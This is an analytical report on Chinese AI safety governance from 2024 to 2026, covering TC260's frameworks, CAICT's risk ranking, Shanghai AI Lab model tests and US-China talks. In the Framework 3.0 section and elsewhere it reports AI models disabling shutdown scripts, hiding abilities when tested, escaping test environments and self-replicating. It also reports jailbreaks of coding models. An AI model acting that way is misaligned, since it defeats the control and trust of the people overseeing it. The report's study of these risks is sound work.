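On 15 September 2025 TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document. The framework lists nearly thirty risks, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, pairs them with technical countermeasures, and gives advice for each stage of a system's life. China's national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance, according to the official announcement in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Research laboratories,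 universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei also took part.

It also proposes grading risks by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and on what scale. A program that sorts photographs for one small firm would rate low on all three, while an advanced agent that helps run a national power grid would rate high. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from "low" to "extremely serious". This grading would let regulators reserve the most expensive precautions for the most dangerous uses. But Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found it rather general, and the framework leaves each industry's regulators to adapt it.

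According to Sheehan and Singer, the framework contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. It warns that a flaw in a popular model can spread to all the products that others build on it, and that criminals will find it easier to train "malicious models". Its countermeasure is to assess more carefully how flaws spread. That might help contain flaws, but it does nothing to stop criminals from deliberately training malicious models.

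The framework warns that people could lose control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Terrorists might obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. The framework advises developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data. A company could do this and an inspector could check it, but it doesn't fully address the danger, because a model with clean training data can still look up a dangerous document.

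Version 1.0 of the framework, released in September 2024, already said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. Version 2.0 added that this might follow a sudden leap in the system's intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control a governing principle. It called for humans to keep the final say at critical stages and for developers to build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Such a switch is worth having for ordinary malfunctions, but it would be much less useful in the framework's loss-of-control scenario, because the system may have copied itself to machines that its operators can't reach.

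### How a framework becomes a standard

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding rules much faster than the United States would. Four months after version 1.0 came out, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and the labelling standards were in force by the following September. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard on classifying and grading risks.

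The labelling example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules were coming anyway. Chinese regulations had called for labels since 2022, and the CAC published the draft labelling rules in September 2024, the same month as version 1.0. A better test is whether the newer material on weapons and loss of control reaches binding standards, and there is less evidence that it has. The closest case is a set of guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, which the CAC issued jointly with other agencies in May 2026. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under them, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

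### What version 3.0 changed

TC260 released version 3.0 of its safety framework on 14 September 2026. It treats agents and embodied AI, such as robots, as separate classes of risk, and adds an appendix on managing agents. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng attributes the changes to models having moved from answering questions to performing tasks, so that their actions in software now affect the physical world.

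The language on loss of control is also much less speculative. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes behaviour already reported in AI models. Some had disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and some had hidden their abilities when they detected that they were being tested. Others had broken out of test environments to improve their scores and intruded into real systems outside. The document doesn't name the models, but the problem also occurred in a Chinese one. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the British AI Security Institute's test environment in August. The preface to version 3.0 adds that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that humans may become unable to predict or control its speed and direction.

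Version 3.0 commits its drafters to studying common guidelines for "catastrophic risks" from AI, but the same paragraph calls innovation and development the first priority. Its list of risks also includes export controls by "individual countries", which can cut off supplies of chips and software. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, and export controls are a security risk. They may even slow the arrival of the systems that the preface warns about.

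Version 3.0 is more candid about open models than version 2.0 was. It says that users can remove or weaken their safeguards and that a developer can't repair every copy after release. It also criticises closed models for being hard for outsiders to audit. In an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television presenter said that the framework draws red lines for downloading and using open-source models. These red lines are advisory because version 3.0, like its predecessors, isn't mandatory. Wen expects regulators to use it as a benchmark when they inspect companies, which would give it some practical effect.

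Officials acknowledged that the inspections need improvement. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from China National Radio's website, Wang Zhiwei of a CAC technical centre said that China urgently needed regular professional tests to find contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. Another official described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. If regulators carry this out, it will do more for safety than another list of risks, because companies' assessments of their own products are more reliable when someone is likely to check them.

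### Emergencies and the law

A week after Framework 2.0, TC260 published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. They sort incidents into three types: harmful content, data security and cyberattacks. They grade each incident by the importance of the services or data affected, the business losses and the harm to society. Level 1, the most serious, includes large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. Level 2 includes mass leaks of sensitive personal data, and levels 3 and 4 cover lesser incidents.

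The guidelines say companies should prepare response teams, hold drills, monitor their models, and suspend or retrain a model when something goes wrong. Companies should also report significant incidents to regulators and review them afterwards. These steps add some of the detail missing from the July Action Plan's call for emergency mechanisms. But Concordia AI notes that the guidelines don't mention loss of control, and that their only dangerous-misuse cases involve cyberattacks. A company whose model escaped its test environment could use the reporting channel, but would have to decide for itself how serious the incident was and how to respond.

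On 28 October 2025 China revised its Cybersecurity Law for the first time since 2017 and added an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting research, data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It appears in the law's chapter on support and promotion and gives AI developers no new duties. It is useful mainly because it puts AI safety into a national law that ministries can cite when they write more detailed rules.

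China still had no general AI law in December 2026. Concordia AI sees the Cybersecurity Law amendment as part of a strategy to add AI provisions to existing laws instead. In a 2025 article in *Science*, the lead drafters of two unofficial Chinese AI bills and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek argued for simplifying the existing rules, possibly by combining them in one law. They pointed out that current regulation focuses on companies that offer AI services and exempts research and the release of open-source models. They generally supported this approach but recommended more caution with frontier models. A general law could address this concern by placing duties on developers before they release a model's weights.

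In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. The bills that Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered that October were still drafts written by experts.

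## How seriously was China taking catastrophic AI risk, and how did Western analysts judge it?

On 21 January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and one of the Communist Party's top seven officials, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked international competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a very likely danger that people neglect. He said that China wouldn't join in reckless competition, and compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence. Concordia AI points out that top officials rarely call a specific risk a gray rhino, and that government action tended to follow when they did so in finance. But Ding was warning about a race between countries, which China had its own reasons to criticise while the United States was restricting the supply of chips to China.

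A month later the government added AI safety to its National Emergency Response Plan. The revised plan of 25 February, which replaced one from 2005, lists it among the risks that officials should monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later, at a Politburo study session, Xi Jinping described AI safety as a critical part of national security. Officials now had a reason to monitor AI, but they still had no procedure for the worst cases, because the emergency guidelines that TC260 issued in September don't cover loss of control. In April the Politburo held a session on AI. Zheng Nanning, who later warned publicly about self-improving systems, briefed the members, so they may have heard about extreme risks.

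The central government was more specific in a November white paper on arms control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes it as apparently the first document issued directly by the central government to highlight the danger of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses. The white paper's passages on nuclear, biological and cyber threats don't mention AI. China had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the international chemical weapons watchdog, which may explain the focus on chemicals.

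### What companies promised

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. They promised to fund safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and research the safety of newer systems such as agents and robots. The AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with the state think tank CAICT, sponsored the commitments. CAICT asked the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying them out.

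The commitments resemble those that AI companies from several countries, including three Chinese companies, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In a January commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Scott Singer thought the similarity could bring the two industries closer together. However, the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on defining thresholds for critical risks. Thresholds are the demanding part because a developer that states which risks are intolerable also makes public when it ought to stop.

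A revised version of the promises came out at the World AI Conference in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, the first five stayed the same. The sixth now included preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations, but it no longer mentioned agents or robots and didn't define the frontier risks. A new seventh promise was to take part in international dialogue. CAICT also published summaries of 43 common safety practices, which were too generic to show what any particular company was doing.

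Sources disagree on whether DeepSeek signed the revision. AI Frontiers calls it the most notable company missing from the second round. Concordia AI, describing the signatories on CAICT's new website, counts five new companies (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) in addition to the original 17, which would make 22, including DeepSeek. Both could be right if the website kept the names of everyone who had signed the first version, in which case DeepSeek had neither withdrawn nor renewed its promise.

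In October 2025 AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Around that time, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies worldwide had a frontier safety framework, which sets out the tests and precautions a developer intends to apply as its models become more capable.

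No later audit of the Chinese signatories seems to have replaced the October finding, but several Chinese companies took safety measures in 2026. Concordia AI reports that ByteDance set up a safety department, Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and Moonshot's Kimi got new curbs on cyber offence. It also reports that thirteen companies have signed commitments on agent safety. However, Graylin and colleagues found in 2026 that China's leading laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. Several people told them that American chip restrictions made this worse by leaving less computing power for tests. This argument suits people who want the restrictions lifted, but a company short of chips does have to choose between testing its current model and training the next one.

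### The Shanghai laboratory's tests

The most substantial Chinese work on catastrophic risk in 2025 was the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for developers of general-purpose models. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published it with Concordia AI in July. The framework analyzes each danger by where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible.

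The framework then sets a red line, which marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line, which is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. Developers can release a model in the green zone, below both lines, and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough.

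In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), researchers applied these limits to 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, all from DeepSeek or Alibaba, and ten were Western, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tests covered seven areas:

| Risk area | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find hidden text; turning a software flaw into a working attack | All models green |
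| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge and refusal of dangerous requests; finding errors in biological laboratory procedures | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through conversation | Most models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
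| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow the assigned goal while secretly pursuing another | All models green |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy of itself on other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents cooperating to defraud people | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The biological and chemical result is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers said they would need much more detailed work before making further claims. They also found that newer models were gradually getting less safe on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

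AI Frontiers called the Shanghai laboratory's work a significant step forward because Chinese evaluators had previously paid little attention to strategic deception or to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers used Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing software. But the laboratory left its own models out of the 18 it tested, and it had no evident power to make DeepSeek or Alibaba suspend a model that crossed a red line.

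### CAICT's ranking

On 24 November 2025, CAICT published a 58-page report ranking AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the relevant technology. CAICT gave loss of control over artificial general intelligence a "medium-low" priority, judging the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term and dependent on immature technology. Data leaks from chatbots ranked higher, at medium, because they are common, even though each does less damage.

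This is a reasonable way to set an inspector's immediate priorities, but it works less well for a danger that takes years to prepare for. Such a risk stays near the bottom of the list until the technology matures, when there may be little time left to develop a defence. CAICT seems to have recognised this, since it also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

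China took cyberattacks much more seriously. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced methods to bypass the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time.

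The report doesn't discuss CBRN weapons, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, had warned about them in July. CAICT acknowledged that foreign evaluations focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with Chinese laws, policies and values.

Its own safety benchmark had already narrowed. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in the newsletter ChinAI, notes that the first version, in April 2024, tested whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. The first-quarter 2025 update gave results only for hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact.

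### What Western analysts made of it

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the most optimistic view. He saw the Shanghai tests as evidence that Chinese researchers were studying the same risks as their British and American counterparts, with similar methods, and wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". The evidence supports this for the Shanghai laboratory, but one laboratory is weak evidence about China as a whole, and CAICT's report four months later showed that another leading evaluator had different priorities.

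The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements going back years to argue that China is willing to coordinate on AI. They come from Xi and other leaders, and from scientists such as Zeng Yi, who said that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. The memo is good evidence that a Western government proposing talks would find people in China who understand the subject. But Zeng doesn't set policy, and the statements can't show how often officials act on them.

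In June 2025, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) proposed the July conference as an early test of whether top leaders would engage with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. By October they had concluded in AI Frontiers, based partly on CnAISDA's lack of staff and money, that China put development and growth ahead of safety and had taken little substantive action on risks that could be global in scale.

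Sheehan and Singer agreed that China gave more weight to development, in both words and practice, but they took its technical documents more seriously. They argued that TC260's Framework 2.0 was mainly for a Chinese audience, because the CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than waiting for the UN General Assembly a week later. If they are right, the framework's warnings about weapons and loss of control are better evidence of what officials believe than a speech in Davos, since officials have little reason to exaggerate their concern to a domestic audience.

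Alex Colville of the China Media Project thought that Clark and Singer were wrong to infer shared beliefs from shared vocabulary. Colville argued that the party puts political security first when it talks about *anquan*. Many of the companies that signed the December commitments had also helped write the security standard for chatbots. A key body in drafting that standard had helped produce sample test questions that treated advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

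Colville also tested three chatbots, asking each in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 named no programmes and said that the Chinese government was working hard to preserve the culture of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some but also praised government initiatives. When asked about democratisation in Taiwan, Zhipu's model denied that any such process existed.

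The test covered only three chatbots and a couple of questions, but the answers fit what the standard requires. They show that political control works, but not that Chinese developers ignore catastrophic risks, because a company can censor a model and also test whether it helps people make weapons. Colville's point about priorities is stronger, since a company must pass the CAC's political tests before it can launch a chatbot, but nobody stops it from launching one if it breaks its voluntary safety promises.

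In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) goes further and treats advanced Chinese models as a threat to American national security. Remler argues that Chinese law obliges every company to help the intelligence services, so the Communist Party can use any company's AI for surveillance, espionage or war. Even if the party does nothing, Remler adds, cheap downloadable models spread its ideology and their own security flaws abroad. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. Remler wants the US government to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release.

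Remler describes Chinese AI governance as an instrument of political control and "not about safety in the Western sense". This is too sweeping. Remler's evidence is that Framework 2.0 lists "challenges to existing social order" and supply-chain safety as risks, but the same list includes weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The finding about malicious instructions is also a reason for better Chinese safety testing, which would protect Americans too.

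Much of the disagreement arises because analysts look at different evidence. Clark and MIRI rely on research and statements, where concern about catastrophe is easy to find. Colville and Remler look at binding rules and finished products, where political control dominates. The Carnegie analysts compare the two and find a gap. A party that wants to control everything also has a strong reason to fear AI that nobody controls. Sheehan and Singer make this connection when they write that AI might escape human, "and therefore the party's", control.

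Analysts disagree about what to do. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer out of self-interest and the two exchange information about threats and testing methods. Sheehan doesn't think this requires trust, because technical conversations soon reveal whether the other side has thought hard about a risk. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing won't negotiate on safety in good faith, and that Washington should combine a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls.

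### The evidence from 2026

The optimists' best evidence is Xi's speech to the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, in which he said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* identifies this as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but expresses doubt that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. However, Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks from secondary ones, and "inherent" may refer to flaws in the models themselves.

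Practice changed less. Graylin and colleagues reported after the July conference that regulators still focused on content rather than catastrophic misuse or loss of control. In September, however, China's AI regulator flagged loss of control and the biological risks of AI, according to Concordia AI.

Concordia AI's measurements suggest that the dangers were growing faster than the safeguards. It runs a platform that tracks the risks of leading Chinese and Western models. The first results, in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, showed that over the previous year the highest risk score had risen by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk, while the risk from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models rose early and later fell in some areas. In May 2026 Concordia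 AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August its risk scores had risen severalfold, though some of that increase may come from a change in method, since it had launched a new version of the platform in July.

### Talks with Washington

The United States and China had last held formal talks on AI risks in May 2024. Those talks led to an agreement that November between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. A participant in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* recalled that Beijing was at first unwilling to engage with the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration then began by dismissing AI safety entirely.

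Xi and Trump agreed to start a new AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. China's announcement gave no agenda. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and suggested narrower steps, such as exchanges on testing methods and a channel for reporting incidents. Xiao reasoned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other.

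Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first session took place in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. The setting was awkward because Sheehan had warned in July that the dialogue mustn't become a place where China offers more safety in exchange for looser chip controls, and trade negotiators routinely make such exchanges.

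The talks produced a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Xi and Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents at their Washington summit later that month, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Bessent still described the channel as being established, in remarks carried by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

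Beijing gives up little by agreeing to a channel, so its agreement doesn't settle the argument between Sheehan and McGuire. A better test would be whether China uses the channel to report something embarrassing, such as the escape of Moonshot's Kimi K3 from a British test environment in August.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Beijing understands the commitment the same way, it goes well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. Bessent also described it more narrowly, as a ban on launching "major" military operations without a human, which would let each army decide what counts as major.
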